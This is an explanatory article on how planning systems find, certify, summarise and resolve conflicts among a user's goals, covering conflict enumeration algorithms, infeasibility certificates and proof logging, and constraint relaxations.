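The experiments covered 12 domains, including Beluga, a new domain about unloading aircraft parts at Airbus. Beluga's largest tasks were of realistic size and too big for the exact method. With up to three departures allowed, the approximation finished at least as many tasks as the exact method in every domain. It also helped the system produce plans. Within two minutes, searches that counted departures found plans for 15% more tasks than a standard planner, and searches that compared probabilities found plans for 8% more.

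A simpler approximation is to run the exact search and stop it when time runs out. Eifler and colleagues compared the two approaches by measuring the share of all goal sets that each showed to be achievable. A higher share is closer to the truth, since neither method counts an unachievable set as achievable. On tasks small enough for the exact method, stopping early approached the right answer faster in 9 of the 12 domains. On larger tasks under the 75% cost limit, at least one of the two policy-guided searches did better in 7 of the 8 domains compared. In 4 domains, the search that counted departures reached more than twice the share that the exact search reached when stopped early.

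The results warrant caution, partly because the exact answers for the larger tasks are unknown, so a method can outperform the others and still be far from correct. The policy had also been trained on some of the test tasks, and the share ranged from none in Beluga to 84% in another domain. Training took up to eight hours per domain, but the policy then works for every task in that domain.

### Finding one conflict instead of all

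A user who has enforced an impossible set of goals may need only one conflict to get started, and finding one takes much less computation than finding them all. The program removes each goal in turn and tests whether the remaining goals can be achieved together. If they can, it puts the goal back; otherwise, the goal stays out. The goals left at the end form a minimal conflict, found with only one test per goal.

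In the afternoon example, suppose the program tries leaving out the visit first. The match, cooking and shopping still take six hours, which is too long for the afternoon, so the visit stays out. Leaving out any of the other three would make the rest fit, so the program reports {match, cooking, shopping}. If it had started with cooking, it would have reported {match, shopping, visit}. Both answers are correct, and which one the program reports depends only on the order of its tests.

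QuickXplain, an algorithm Ulrich Junker published in 2004, deliberately uses this order. Given a ranking of the goals, it finds a conflict that explains why the highest-ranked goals cannot all be met. The idea is easiest to follow when goals are added one at a time. Suppose the ranking is match, cooking, shopping, visit. The program adds goals in this order until they no longer fit, which happens at shopping, so shopping belongs to the conflict. It then starts again with shopping included. The match still fits, but adding cooking takes the total to six hours, so cooking belongs to the conflict too. With shopping and cooking included, the match no longer fits, so it also belongs to the conflict and completes it.

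QuickXplain reaches the same result faster by repeatedly splitting the list of goals in half and adding or discarding them in blocks. For a conflict of two goals among 1,024, it needs at most about 40 tests, while trying the goals one at a time would take around a thousand. It saves few tests when the conflict contains a large part of the list.

Relying on a ranking is also the method's main weakness here, because users may not know their priorities yet. For that reason, Eifler decided against ranking the goals.

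MARCO, an algorithm from constraint solving, finds conflicts one after another and can stop at any time. It picks a set of goals not yet known to be achievable or unachievable and tests it. If the set is unachievable, MARCO removes goals until it has a minimal conflict. If the set is achievable, MARCO adds goals until adding any other would make the set unachievable. It then rules out every set whose status follows from the result, and picks another. A user can see the first conflict after a few tests while the program looks for more. Eifler notes that an older algorithm, CAMUS, is faster when listing all the conflicts is practical, but that MARCO can still find some when it isn't.

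Ijima and Yawata (2026), in *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration*, used a neural network to reduce the number of tests per conflict. The network takes the conflicts and corrections found so far and suggests which requirements to remove next. A conventional procedure then tests the suggestion and repairs it if necessary. A bad guess can waste time but cannot cause the program to report a false conflict.

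Each method could run up to 10,000 tests, and the totals here count minimal conflicts and the largest satisfiable sets together. On small logic problems, MARCO found an average of 211 with the network and 120 without it. On larger ones, it found 131 instead of 54. The network had trained only on small logic problems, but it also helped with graph coloring, where the total more than doubled on average. On a more varied collection of problems with numbers and other data types, the average gain was 30%. The network did not transfer well to other enumeration algorithms. Combining it with one called ReMUS reduced the total after 10,000 tests by a quarter.

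Ijima and Yawata did not evaluate the network on planning tasks. It should help most when each test is slow, such as when a planner has to start from scratch. It would help less with symbolic search, which already makes each test fast.

### One sentence for many conflicts

A faster search does not help a user who receives 74,613 conflicts, as in the ball-carrying robot example. That is exactly the number of ways to choose 6 balls from 22. The balls are interchangeable and the robot had time to move five of them, so "You can move at most five of the 22 balls" would replace the whole list. Eifler and colleagues suggested a similar summary for the card game Freecell.

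A program could look for such cases by checking whether swapping two goals leaves the list of conflicts unchanged. In the afternoon example, cooking, shopping and the visit pass this test, even though they do not all take the same time. Each of the three conflicts consists of the match and two of these goals, so the system can tell the parent that the match can be combined with only one other goal.

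The check is necessary because a plausible summary can easily be wrong. If the parent had four free hours, the match would leave one hour, enough for shopping but not for cooking or the visit. The summary "The match leaves room for one other goal" would then mislead a parent who wanted to cook.

Eifler's thesis also suggests summaries based on features the goals share, such as "all the X-ray images conflict with the soil sample". Eifler leaves the choice of features to future work, since it may depend on the current plan and on what the user has already asked.

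A system can also list corrections instead of conflicts, and Eifler notes that the list of corrections can be exponentially shorter. It can also be much longer. Suppose someone wants to attend two events on each of ten evenings, and the two events on each evening clash. There are ten conflicts but 1,024 minimal corrections, because the person has to choose which event to drop each evening. A system could count both lists and show the shorter one, provided that the shorter list still answers the user's question.

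### Which conflict to show

When a system shows only some of the conflicts, which ones it shows can influence what the user gives up. A parent who has enforced all four goals and sees only {match, cooking, shopping} will probably consider dropping one of those three. The visit isn't among them, although it is in two of the three conflicts. A parent who sees {match, shopping, visit} might consider postponing the visit instead.

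Whoever sets the order of the tests has considerable control over which goals appear in the explanation. If the program always tries leaving out a particular goal first, that goal appears only if it is in every conflict. In the afternoon example, a designer could keep cooking, shopping or the visit out of the explanation this way, but not the match. A travel company could hide its most profitable extra the same way whenever a customer's wishes exceed the budget. Each conflict shown would be real and minimal, so checking it would not reveal the omission.

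Well-meant choices about which conflicts to show can have a similar effect. Eifler suggests giving priority to conflicts that resemble the question. For example, researchers who ask about an X-ray image of a crater might first see conflicts with other X-ray images or with other measurements at the crater, which are probably the easiest to understand. But if the researchers care least about a preference for a certain route on the other side of the map, a conflict involving that route would be the most useful one to see. Neither Eifler nor Ijima and Yawata tested whether the selection changes what people decide, so the size of the effect is unknown.

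One safeguard would be to choose conflicts that together include every goal found in any conflict. In the afternoon example, {match, cooking, shopping} and {match, cooking, visit} are enough. But a parent who saw only these two might drop cooking, which resolves both, and then discover that the match, shopping and the visit do not fit together either. The user therefore needs to know when the list is incomplete.

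## Can a user check that the goals really conflict?

A user can check a plan by going through it step by step. A conflict is harder to check because it concerns every possible plan, including those the user never sees. The solver that reported it may also have a bug. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, Le Berre and colleagues, 2025) points out that even mature solvers sometimes report that a problem has no solution when it has one. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) mentions a contest whose organizers tried to discourage guessing with a rule that a planner would be disqualified from a whole domain if it wrongly reported a task there as unsolvable.

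An infeasibility certificate solves this problem by giving a proof that does not rely on the solver. A minimal conflict identifies which goals clash but does not prove that they do. If the system reports that the match, cooking and shopping conflict, the parent knows where the problem lies but has no evidence for it. The certificate supplies the evidence by showing that these goals take 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 hours, when the parent has only five free. However, a valid certificate may not help much in choosing what to drop. The sum 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8 proves that the four goals do not all fit, but does not show that dropping the visit would leave the conflict unresolved.

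### Adding up the inequalities

The sum of hours is a simple case of a general method. Let m, c, s and v stand for how much of the match, cooking, shopping and the visit the parent does, so that 1 means the whole activity and 0 means none of it. The parent wants the first three in full, and the visit is optional. Multiplying each requirement by a suitable weight gives:

| Requirement | Weight | Result |
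|---|---|---|
| m ≥ 1 | 3 | 3 ≤ 3m |
| c ≥ 1 | 2 | 2 ≤ 2c |
| s ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 ≤ s |
| v ≥ 0 | 2 | 0 ≤ 2v |
| 3m + 2c + s + 2v ≤ 5 | 1 | 3m + 2c + s + 2v ≤ 5 |

Adding the five results cancels all the variables and leaves 6 ≤ 5. Any afternoon that met all five requirements would also have to satisfy this false inequality, so no such afternoon exists.

Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, guarantees that this always works for linear inequalities. Write the requirements as aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, where x is a list of variables that can take any real values. Then exactly one of the following is true:

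- Some x satisfies all the inequalities.
- There are weights yᵢ ≥ 0 for which Σ yᵢaᵢ = 0 and Σ yᵢbᵢ < 0, so that the weighted sum reads 0 ≤ a negative number.

A solution and suitable weights cannot both exist, for the reason just given. The harder half of the lemma is that suitable weights exist whenever there is no solution. Finding them may take a solver a long time, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

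Programs for linear optimization can also report an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that has no solution but gains one if any constraint is removed. It is the same idea as a minimal conflict, except that it can include any constraint in the model, not just goals. The five requirements in the table form an IIS. Even v ≥ 0 is necessary, because without it v could be −0.5, which would free up the missing hour. Telling a parent that the number of visits can't be negative doesn't help them, so a system that explains goal conflicts should keep such constraints fixed and look only for goals to remove.

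Commercial optimizers usually have a command for finding an IIS. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* describes X-MILP, a system by Lera-Leri and colleagues that uses one of these optimizers to answer questions about a proposed solution. X-MILP adds the user's request as a constraint and, if this leaves no solution, presents an IIS as the explanation. This IIS may not be the smallest, but in the tests the smallest was shorter by more than two constraints in only 7% of cases and took about ten thousand times as long to find.

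A user who is shown an IIS still has to trust the solver that the constraints conflict, and rounding can make the solver unreliable. One benchmark problem in the same paper includes the requirement 0.9a + b = c, where a, b and c are whole numbers. The values 60, 3 and 57 satisfy it. But computers cannot store 0.9 exactly in binary. If the stored value is taken literally, the equation conflicts with the permitted ranges of a, b and c, because no whole numbers in those ranges satisfy it.

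In another benchmark, rounding removes a real conflict. Two solvers both reported that a set of 118 constraints had no solution, which is true of the decimals in the original file. But the constraints do have a solution with the rounded numbers the solvers used, although some of the solution's values are around 10²⁴. A certificate in exact arithmetic avoids this confusion, provided that it uses the numbers the user meant.

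### When only whole numbers will do

Farkas' lemma allows fractions, but a parent either visits grandmother or does not. This makes no difference for the match, cooking and shopping, which do not fit even if the parent may do part of an activity, but it can matter in other cases. Suppose the parent wants to fill exactly three hours with only cooking and the visit, which take two hours each. This is impossible with whole activities, but cooking and half a visit would satisfy 2c + 2v = 3. That fractional solution also satisfies every weighted sum of the requirements, so no choice of weights can produce a contradiction.

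A proof has to use the fact that c and v are whole numbers. Dividing 2c + 2v ≤ 3 by 2 gives c + v ≤ 1.5, which for whole numbers means c + v ≤ 1. Dividing 2c + 2v ≥ 3 by 2 gives c + v ≥ 1.5, so c + v ≥ 2. These two results contradict each other.

Real problems can need millions of such steps, so solvers record them in a file as they work, which is called proof logging. It is best established for Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which deal with yes-or-no variables and requirements that at least one of several things be true. A SAT solver derives new requirements from the old ones and writes each of them to the log. A separate checker assumes the opposite of each new requirement and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction.

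For example, suppose the parent must make a phone call at six or seven, the match rules out six, and the visit rules out seven. The solver might derive a new requirement that the parent must skip the match or the visit. To test this, the checker assumes that the parent does both. That leaves no time for the call, which is a contradiction, so the new requirement is correct and the checker can use it in later steps. If the checker reaches a contradiction while following the log without making any assumption, the original requirements have no solution.

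Koops and colleagues write that producing these logs typically adds less than 10% to the solving time. The main track of the annual SAT competition has required them for a decade.

Pseudo-Boolean solvers also use yes-or-no variables, but their requirements can be weighted sums, such as the five-hour limit, so following forced consequences is not always enough to show a conflict. In an example from Koops and colleagues, the requirements can only hold if exactly one and a half of three variables are true. No single variable is forced to be true or false, so there are no consequences to follow, and Farkas' lemma does not help because a fractional solution exists. The solver therefore has to log how it derived each requirement by adding, multiplying, and dividing with rounding. A program called VeriPB checks these steps and fills in missing details. A second program, CakePB, which has a machine-checked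 proof of its own correctness, then checks the completed proof.

The researchers tested this on problems from a 2024 solver competition. For the solver RoundingSat, which solved 555 of them, logging added a median of 2.7% to the running time and at most 46%. Checking took a median of 1.4 times as long as solving, and at most 19 times as long among the proofs that could be checked. Nine proofs could not be checked because a checker ran out of memory, and one because it did not fit into 100 gigabytes of disk space. Adding the logs also revealed bugs in the solver that extensive testing had missed.

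Logging is also practical for solvers that search for the best trade-offs between several objectives. *Certifying Pareto Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* reports average overheads of 14% to 29%, depending on the solving method.

### Sets of states that no action can leave

In planning, the order of the actions matters, and a proof has to cover sequences of any length. Eriksson and colleagues do this with a set of states, where a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The set proves that a task has no plan if it meets three conditions:

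1. It contains the initial state.
2. Every action possible in one of its states leads to another state in the set.
3. It contains no state in which all the required goals are met.

A plan would have to start inside the set and end outside it, but no action leaves the set. The method works for every task that has no plan, because the set of all reachable states meets the three conditions.

For the afternoon, a suitable set contains every state in which the hours left plus the durations of the completed activities total at most five. The total starts at five, because five hours are left and nothing is complete. Completing an activity reduces the hours left by its duration and adds the same amount to the completed durations, so the total doesn't change. Repeating an activity lowers the total. Completing the match, cooking and shopping would bring the total to at least six, so the set contains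 no state in which all three are done.

This set includes some states that the parent could never reach, which is harmless and allows the set to be described with one inequality instead of a list. In larger tasks, the description might be a logical formula or a binary decision diagram, the compressed chart that symbolic search uses to store reachable states. Eriksson and colleagues show that the diagram from a completed symbolic search is already a certificate. If it also records the time used, the same diagram can certify every conflict in the task, since only the third condition depends on the goals.

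Eriksson and colleagues tested their certificates on 702 unsolvable tasks, using one planner with two methods of estimating the distance to the goal. With the better method, the ordinary planner proved 223 tasks unsolvable within 30 minutes. A version that also produced certificates proved 191, and a separate checker confirmed 155 of these within its four-hour limit. With the other method, the numbers were 212, 136 and 123. In this early prototype, about 30% of the ordinary planner's results with the better method, and 42% with the other, did not lead to a checked proof.

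*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) adapts pseudo-Boolean proof logs to planning and extends the three conditions to pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it. The resulting certificates prove that no plan costs less than a given amount. This suits oversubscription well, because the goals often conflict only under a cost limit. For example, a certificate that no plan with the match, cooking and shopping takes less than six hours proves that the three do not fit into five hours.

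Dold and colleagues conclude that logging slows A*, a standard search method for finding the lowest-cost plan, by at most a constant factor, provided that the same holds for the method that estimates the remaining cost. They show that this condition holds for one of the two estimation methods they examine. With the other, the extra work for some actions grows with the number of variables in the task. They do not measure the slowdown, so its size in practice remains unknown. Traytel (2026), in *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, gives a machine-checked proof that a valid certificate guarantees the stated minimum cost.

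Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, deal with actions that take time and can overlap. Their system translates the planning task into timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks. An existing program analyzes the automata and produces a certificate, which a verified checker confirms. They also proved that the translation preserves every plan, so a proof that the automata cannot reach the goal also applies to the planning task.

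The verified system proved 75 of 397 benchmark tasks unsolvable, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Five methods whose answers were not verified proved between 2 and 146 unsolvable. The verified system was competitive with some of them, but 68 of its 75 successes came from a single domain.

Its correctness proof runs to about 43,000 lines. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the proof to quantities such as battery levels. The proof assistant Isabelle checks every step, so users do not have to trust Claude's work. They still have to trust Isabelle, the compiler, the hardware, and two unverified programs that prepare the planning task.

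### Proving that every goal is needed

A certificate for {match, cooking, shopping} proves that the three goals conflict. To show that the conflict is minimal, the system must also establish that every smaller subset is achievable. It only needs to test the three pairs left when one goal is removed, because every subset of an achievable set is also achievable. *The Sets of Power* (Marques-Silva, Mencía and Mencía, 2024) describes this shortcut as vital for practical algorithms and shows that it applies far beyond planning.

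A minimal conflict of k goals therefore needs one infeasibility certificate and k plans. For the three goals in the example, the parent can check:

- the sum 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is more than the five hours available
- a plan with the match and cooking, which takes five hours
- a plan with the match and shopping, which takes four
- a plan with cooking and shopping, which takes three

With ten goals, this means ten plans instead of a separate plan for each of the 1,023 smaller subsets. Each plan also shows what the user could have after giving up one goal.

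Certificates and plans catch different mistakes. If the system includes a goal irrelevant to the conflict, the certificate can still be valid, but no plan will achieve all the other goals, because they conflict even without it. If the system omits a goal that the conflict depends on, no valid certificate exists. The search near a learned policy can omit such a goal, and asking for a certificate would expose the omission.

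A user may also want to know that the list of conflicts is complete. To check this, the user needs a certificate for each listed conflict and, for each minimal correction, a plan that achieves the remaining goals. In the afternoon example, that means three certificates and four plans. Any set of goals either contains one of the three conflicts or can be achieved by one of the four plans, so no conflict can be missing.

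Checking that a list of conflicts is complete can take a lot of work even when the list is short. In the earlier example of ten evenings with two clashing events each, there are only ten conflicts, but proving that the list is complete would require 1,024 plans.

### What a valid certificate leaves open

Few certificates are as short as the sum of hours. Wang and Abdulaziz note that for most planning formalisms, certificates can grow exponentially with task size in the worst case, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. A person cannot read a log of many gigabytes, so in practice a user has to rely on a checker. This is still better than relying on the solver, because a checker is usually much simpler and may come with its own correctness proof.

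*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) raises a different objection, that such certificates do not help people understand why a task is unsolvable. This is a fair criticism of long machine-made proofs. A useful explanation would show the user the minimal conflict and keep the certificate available for anyone who doubts that the goals conflict.

Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Certifying Grounder* that most certificates cover only the solver's input. A bug in the program that translates the user's description into this input could create a conflict, and the certificate would still be valid. Their translation program also logs its steps, and checking them takes a small multiple of the translation time.

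Some translations also deliberately leave out solutions to speed up the search. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) gives an example in which the solver's log proves that the resulting formula has no solution, but not that leaving those solutions out was justified. Dold and colleagues reduce this risk by having their verifier compare the solver's input with the original planning task.

No checker can establish that the planning task describes the situation correctly, whether a person or a language model wrote it. In the afternoon example, the task assumes that the parent does one thing at a time. If another adult can watch the children at the match, the parent could shop during the game, and the match, cooking and shopping would take only five hours. The certificate would still be correct for the task as written, but the parent would have no real conflict. The parent has a good chance of noticing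 the mistake because the certificate is short and its sum plainly adds the hour of shopping to the three hours of the match.

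## Why do the goals conflict, and what would resolve it?

Once the parent knows that the match, cooking and shopping do not fit together, they will probably ask why. One answer is that the three take more hours than the parent has, but the parent may care more about whether anything can be done. *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* (Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann, 2022) explains a conflict with a relaxation, which is a loosened limit that would make the conflict disappear. Here, the three goals would fit if the parent had one more hour. The parent can then either give up a goal or try to find the hour, perhaps by leaving work early.

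### The smallest loosening that works

A relaxed version of a planning task allows every plan that the original allows, and usually some others. Each original plan must also achieve the same soft goals as before. The system starts with a list of relaxed versions, such as afternoons of six, seven and eight hours, and works out the minimal conflicts in each:

| Free hours | Minimal conflicts |
|---|---|
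| 5 | {match, cooking, shopping}, {match, cooking, visit}, {match, shopping, visit} |
| 6 | {match, cooking, visit} |
| 7 | {match, cooking, shopping, visit} |
| 8 | none |

The system explains a conflict by reporting the smallest relaxation of the task's constraints that would resolve it. Two more hours would resolve the conflict among the match, cooking and the visit, while one more hour would resolve each of the other two conflicts.

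Resolving each conflict separately may not make all the goals achievable together. Two extra hours resolve all three of the original conflicts, but the four goals together still take eight hours. At seven hours, the full set no longer contains any smaller conflicts, so it becomes a minimal conflict itself. Eifler suggests that users who want to resolve several conflicts ask about each one, then take the least relaxed version that covers all the answers. A parent who did this would arrange a seven-hour afternoon, which is an hour too short for all four goals. The parent could not have asked about all four at the start, because Eifler's definition allows questions only about minimal conflicts, although a system that has computed the table could easily answer.

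The thesis also mistakenly states that, unless a relaxation makes all the goals achievable together, every original conflict either remains or becomes part of a larger one. The afternoon is a counterexample, because at six hours the match, cooking and shopping fit, and the only remaining conflict does not involve shopping. The converse is true. Every conflict that remains after a relaxation contains one of the original conflicts, so loosening a limit never makes compatible goals conflict. The algorithms do not need the mistaken claim, because they use the fact that goals achievable under a tight limit are also achievable under a looser one.

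Resolving a conflict can still mean giving up other goals. In Eifler's rover example, eight units of energy are not enough to collect and upload both an image of the ice and a soil sample from the rock. A ninth unit makes this possible, but only if the researchers give up all four of the other measurements.

Some conflicts have several minimal relaxations. In another rover example, from the 2022 paper, the rover can upload data only between times 4 and 6, a window too short for two particular samples. The conflict disappears if the window opens three units earlier or closes one unit later. Neither change includes the other, so the user is shown both and decides which is easier to arrange.

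Eifler wants relaxations to be changes that people could actually make, like charging a phone before a trip or calling to postpone an appointment. Letting a rover take photographs in the dark would also resolve conflicts, but the resulting plans would be useless. In the current system, users specify how far each limit can move. Eifler leaves automating the search for suitable relaxations to future work.

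Making an activity shorter is another kind of relaxation. Eifler does not compute these relaxations separately, and instead treats increasing the supply of a resource as a stand-in for using less of it. This works for one conflict at a time. If dinner took one hour to cook, there would be time for the match, cooking and shopping, just as there would be with an extra hour. But the extra hour would also make room for the match, shopping and the visit, while a quicker dinner would not, because that plan includes no cooking.

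The system also loosens only one limit at a time, which is sometimes not enough. Suppose the parent is free from two to seven, the match runs from two to five, cooking has to start by five, and the shop closes at six. The parent can fit in any two of the match, cooking and shopping, but not all three. Staying free until eight would not help, because the shop would be shut by the time dinner was ready. Keeping the shop open until eight would not help either, because the parent would still be free only until seven. Making both changes would resolve the conflict. Eifler lists such combinations as future work.

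### Finding relaxations for every conflict

To have these answers ready, the system needs all the minimal conflicts under every limit on the list. It could run a separate branch-and-bound search for each limit, but this would repeat work. Eifler and colleagues propose two ways to avoid the repetition, both of which go from the tightest limit to the loosest.

One method passes the sets of goals already known to be achievable on to the next search. Any set that fits into five hours also fits into six, so the six-hour search can skip situations that lead only to sets already found. It still has to find that the match and shopping fit with either cooking or the visit.

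The other method continues a single search. Under a five-hour limit, a parent who has been to the match and cooked has no time left to shop. The program stores the situation that shopping would lead to, and resumes from there when the limit rises to six hours. This avoids exploring the same situations again. However, the program can discard a situation only if it would be useless even under the loosest limit, so it has to keep many that the current limit would rule out.

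Eifler and colleagues constructed tasks in which both methods take exponentially less work than separate searches. In these tasks, a robot can pick up *n* keys in any order, and a search that has not ruled out the keys as irrelevant may examine all 2ⁿ combinations. They also found tasks in which passing on achievable sets takes exponentially less work than continuing one search.

The table shows how many benchmark tasks each method completed. A method completed a task if it found all the conflicts under every limit. "Pruning" means abandoning situations that cannot lead to a new combination of goals. The 2022 experiments allowed two hours and four gigabytes of memory per task. The thesis used a larger collection of tasks.

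| Method | 2022, resources (160 tasks) | 2022, time windows (408) | 2025, resources (1,330) | 2025, time windows (3,250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate searches, no pruning | not tested | not tested | 711 | 2,228 |
| Separate searches with pruning | 61 | 205 | 633 | 1,470 |
| Passing on achievable sets | 81 | 220 | 715 | 1,737 |
| Continuing one search | 52 | 293 | 438 | 2,257 |

In the thesis's experiments, the simplest method, running separate searches without pruning, completed the most tasks overall. The new methods had looked like a clear improvement in 2022, at least when each was used on the right kind of task, but that comparison was with separate searches that used pruning. Pruning involves checking whether a situation can lead to anything new, which often takes more time than it saves unless the program already has a good record of what is achievable. The new methods are still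 useful in some domains. On Parent's Afternoon, continuing one search completed 788 of 1,125 tasks, compared with 584 for the simplest method.

The thesis also describes a neat alternative, which turns the limits themselves into soft goals. Suppose the parent has eight hours but would like to finish within five, six or seven. The program then looks for ordinary minimal conflicts among the activities and these time limits. Four of them contain all the information in the earlier table of hours:

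- within five hours, the match, cooking and shopping
- within five hours, the match, shopping and the visit
- within six hours, the match, cooking and the visit
- within seven hours, all four activities

The program needs a rule that finishing within five hours also means finishing within six. With this rule, the two versions of the method completed 2,672 and 2,795 of the 4,580 tasks, compared with only 107 and 121 without it. These totals were close to the best result of 2,939, and one version completed 863 of the Parent's Afternoon tasks, more than any other method.

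Eifler concludes that about five relaxations are generally feasible for tasks with limited resources, and more for tasks with time windows. But more relaxations do not always give more useful answers. In Parent's Afternoon, lengthening the time window of a single activity had little effect on the average number of conflicts until the window had grown by seven or eight units. This may be because the other activities still had to fit around it. A parent might therefore be told that resolving a conflict would require a shop to stay open all evening, which at least shows that the shop's hours are not the main problem.

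### Where the plan would fail

A relaxation identifies a change that would help, but does not show where an attempt to achieve the goals would fail. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) try to show this by naming the first necessary step that cannot be completed. In their example, a user asks for one taxi for four people, and the system replies that this is impossible. The taxi must hold three passengers before it can hold four, but a new city rule allows only two. The user probably did not know about the rule, so hearing about it explains the refusal.

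Finding such a step takes some care, because a task with no plan has no steps that every plan shares. Sreedharan and colleagues get around this by leaving details out of the task:

1. They look for the simplest version of the task that still has no plan. This determines which details the user needs to hear about, such as the city rule.
2. They simplify the task a little further, until a plan exists, and find subgoals that every plan for this version must reach.
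3. They put the missing details back and check the subgoals in order. The first one that cannot be reached, after reaching all those before it, becomes the explanation.

The system can use the same method to respond to users who think they know how to solve the task. The user describes part of a plan, the system adds it to the requirements, and the explanation shows where that plan fails.

Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, extend the idea to tasks with quantities that change continuously, such as a battery that drains as a rover moves. In their example, a rover has to collect a soil sample and a rock sample on a grid of 25 cells, then drive to its base. Their program first ignores the battery and compares the possible routes. Because of mountains and craters, every route passes through the same seven cells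 in the same order. The program then takes the battery into account and finds that, with ten units of charge, the sixth of these cells is the first the rover cannot reach.

This shows the operators how far the rover would get, but not how much more charge it needs. It may also direct their attention to the wrong place. The rover uses more energy on slopes and when taking samples, so there may be nothing unusual about the cell where the battery runs out.

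Göbelbecker and colleagues proposed a third approach in 2010, called finding excuses. As Eifler and colleagues describe it, an excuse is a set of changes to the starting situation, which can include adding new objects, that would make the task solvable. An excuse can look like a relaxation, for example when it adds fuel. But it explains why the whole task is unsolvable rather than why particular goals conflict, and its main purpose is to find mistakes in the task description. Changing the starting situation can also rule out plans that worked before. If the car started at grandmother's house, the visit might become possible, but the drive to the match might no longer be.

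The taxi example makes the differences easier to see:

| Kind of answer | Answer in the taxi example | What the user can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | Any two of you can ride together, but no three | Decide who rides |
| Relaxation | You could all ride if a taxi were allowed to carry four | Judge whether the limit can change |
| Unreachable subgoal | The taxi cannot hold three people, because of a new city rule | Correct a mistaken belief |
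| Changed starting situation | You could all go if there were a second taxi | Look for another taxi |

Subgoals and waypoints work best when the steps have to happen in a certain order, so they would probably not help much with the five-hour afternoon. The parent can start with any activity and can complete three of them. The first thing the parent cannot reach is having done all four, which the parent already knew. A relaxation is more informative here because the problem is a shortage of time, not an obstacle at any particular point.

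### Repairing plans at work

In workplaces, fixing a conflict is often more urgent than explaining it. Strahl, Hall and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype, developed by Airbus and KU Leuven, that assigns teams of workers to scheduled tasks. A typical problem has about 20 teams and between a few dozen and a thousand tasks, spread over six to 24 hours. A team cannot do two tasks at once and may lack the skills for some of them. On test problems based on historical data, the solver found the best assignment in less than a second on average. When no valid assignment exists, planners can repair the problem in three ways.

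Users can resolve the minimal conflicts one at a time by choosing a requirement to relax in each. Suppose the parent used this method after enforcing all four goals in the five-hour afternoon. The system might first show {match, cooking, shopping}, and the parent drops shopping. It then shows {match, cooking, visit}, and the parent drops the match. Cooking and the visit take four hours, which leaves an hour, enough for shopping. Each choice was sensible, but the parent only needed to drop the match. A system could prevent this by checking at the end whether any dropped goal now fits.

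The planners can also ask for a single minimal correction, which resolves all the conflicts. In the afternoon example, the system might suggest dropping cooking and shopping. The prototype lets users accept only part of a correction, then computes a new one. If the parent agrees to drop shopping but insists on cooking, the system might next suggest dropping the visit too, which leaves the match and cooking.

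A correction can save many rounds. In the earlier example of ten evenings with two clashing events each, going through the conflicts takes ten rounds, while a correction resolves them all in one. But the program then makes the ten choices the user would otherwise have made, and the user may not realize how many alternatives there were.

The third option is to make every task optional and give each one a priority. The solver then finds the best set of tasks to keep, and planners can change the priorities if they dislike the result. This brings back the numerical preferences that goal-conflict explanations were meant to avoid, although adjusting a priority after seeing its effect is probably easier than choosing it in advance. Strahl and colleagues still planned to test how well users understand and accept the tool, and how it affects operations, so it is too early to tell which kind of repair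 planners prefer.

*Human-Centred Feasibility Restoration* (Senthooran, Klapperstueck and colleagues, 2021) describes practical difficulties with a system that arranges equipment in an industrial plant, where a better layout can save millions of dollars. Users can easily make the problem impossible to solve, for example by entering a space too small for the equipment. When the researchers tried standard methods for listing the minimal conflicts, users waited too long and then received hundreds of them, with no advice on what to change. Faster methods that reported only the smallest repair gave users too little choice.

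Their solution combines the two. Each requirement that the user can change gets a slack variable, a number that measures how far it is loosened. A requirement c·x ≤ d becomes c·x ≤ d + s, where s is at least zero. The solver can then look for a layout that needs the least slack.

Changing requirements "as little as possible" can mean changing as few as possible or keeping the largest change as small as possible. Suppose two tanks must be eight meters apart in a space six meters long, ignoring the size of the tanks. If the solver first minimizes the number of requirements it changes, it will either reduce the distance by two meters or lengthen the space by two. If it first minimizes the largest change, it will adjust both by one meter. Senthooran and colleagues use the first rule when users want a quick repair that changes few requirements. They use the second to find the requirements involved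 in the conflict, so that users can choose among them. Users with more time can ask for a list of conflicts, select the requirements they are willing to change, and have the solver calculate how much to change each one.

Unlike Eifler's relaxations, slack variables can loosen several limits together, which would solve the problem of the parent whose shop closes too early. But the solver has to compare the changes. This is easy for the plant layout because all the slack is measured in length. A rover's operators would have to decide how many minutes of upload time are worth one unit of energy, and they may find that as hard as assigning utilities to the goals. Eifler avoids the comparison by showing every minimal relaxation and leaving the choice to the user.

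*Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan, 2022) also suggests changing requirements instead of dropping them. According to Eifler, the method starts with the loosest permitted version of each requirement and tightens the requirements until no solution remains. For the match, cooking and shopping, it would start at eight hours and tighten to six before the goals no longer fit. The method answers one question at a time, without computing every conflict in advance. *Investigating Explanations of Infeasibility* (Aliu, 2025) combines minimal conflicts, corrections and small changes to the constraints in a tool for industrial scheduling.

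Some tools explain a conflict without showing exactly what would resolve it. Eifler and colleagues describe a scheduling system for NASA's Mars 2020 rover that shows which constraints kept an activity out of the schedule, but not how much they would have to be relaxed. An operator can see that there isn't enough energy for the activity, but has to work out how much more is needed.

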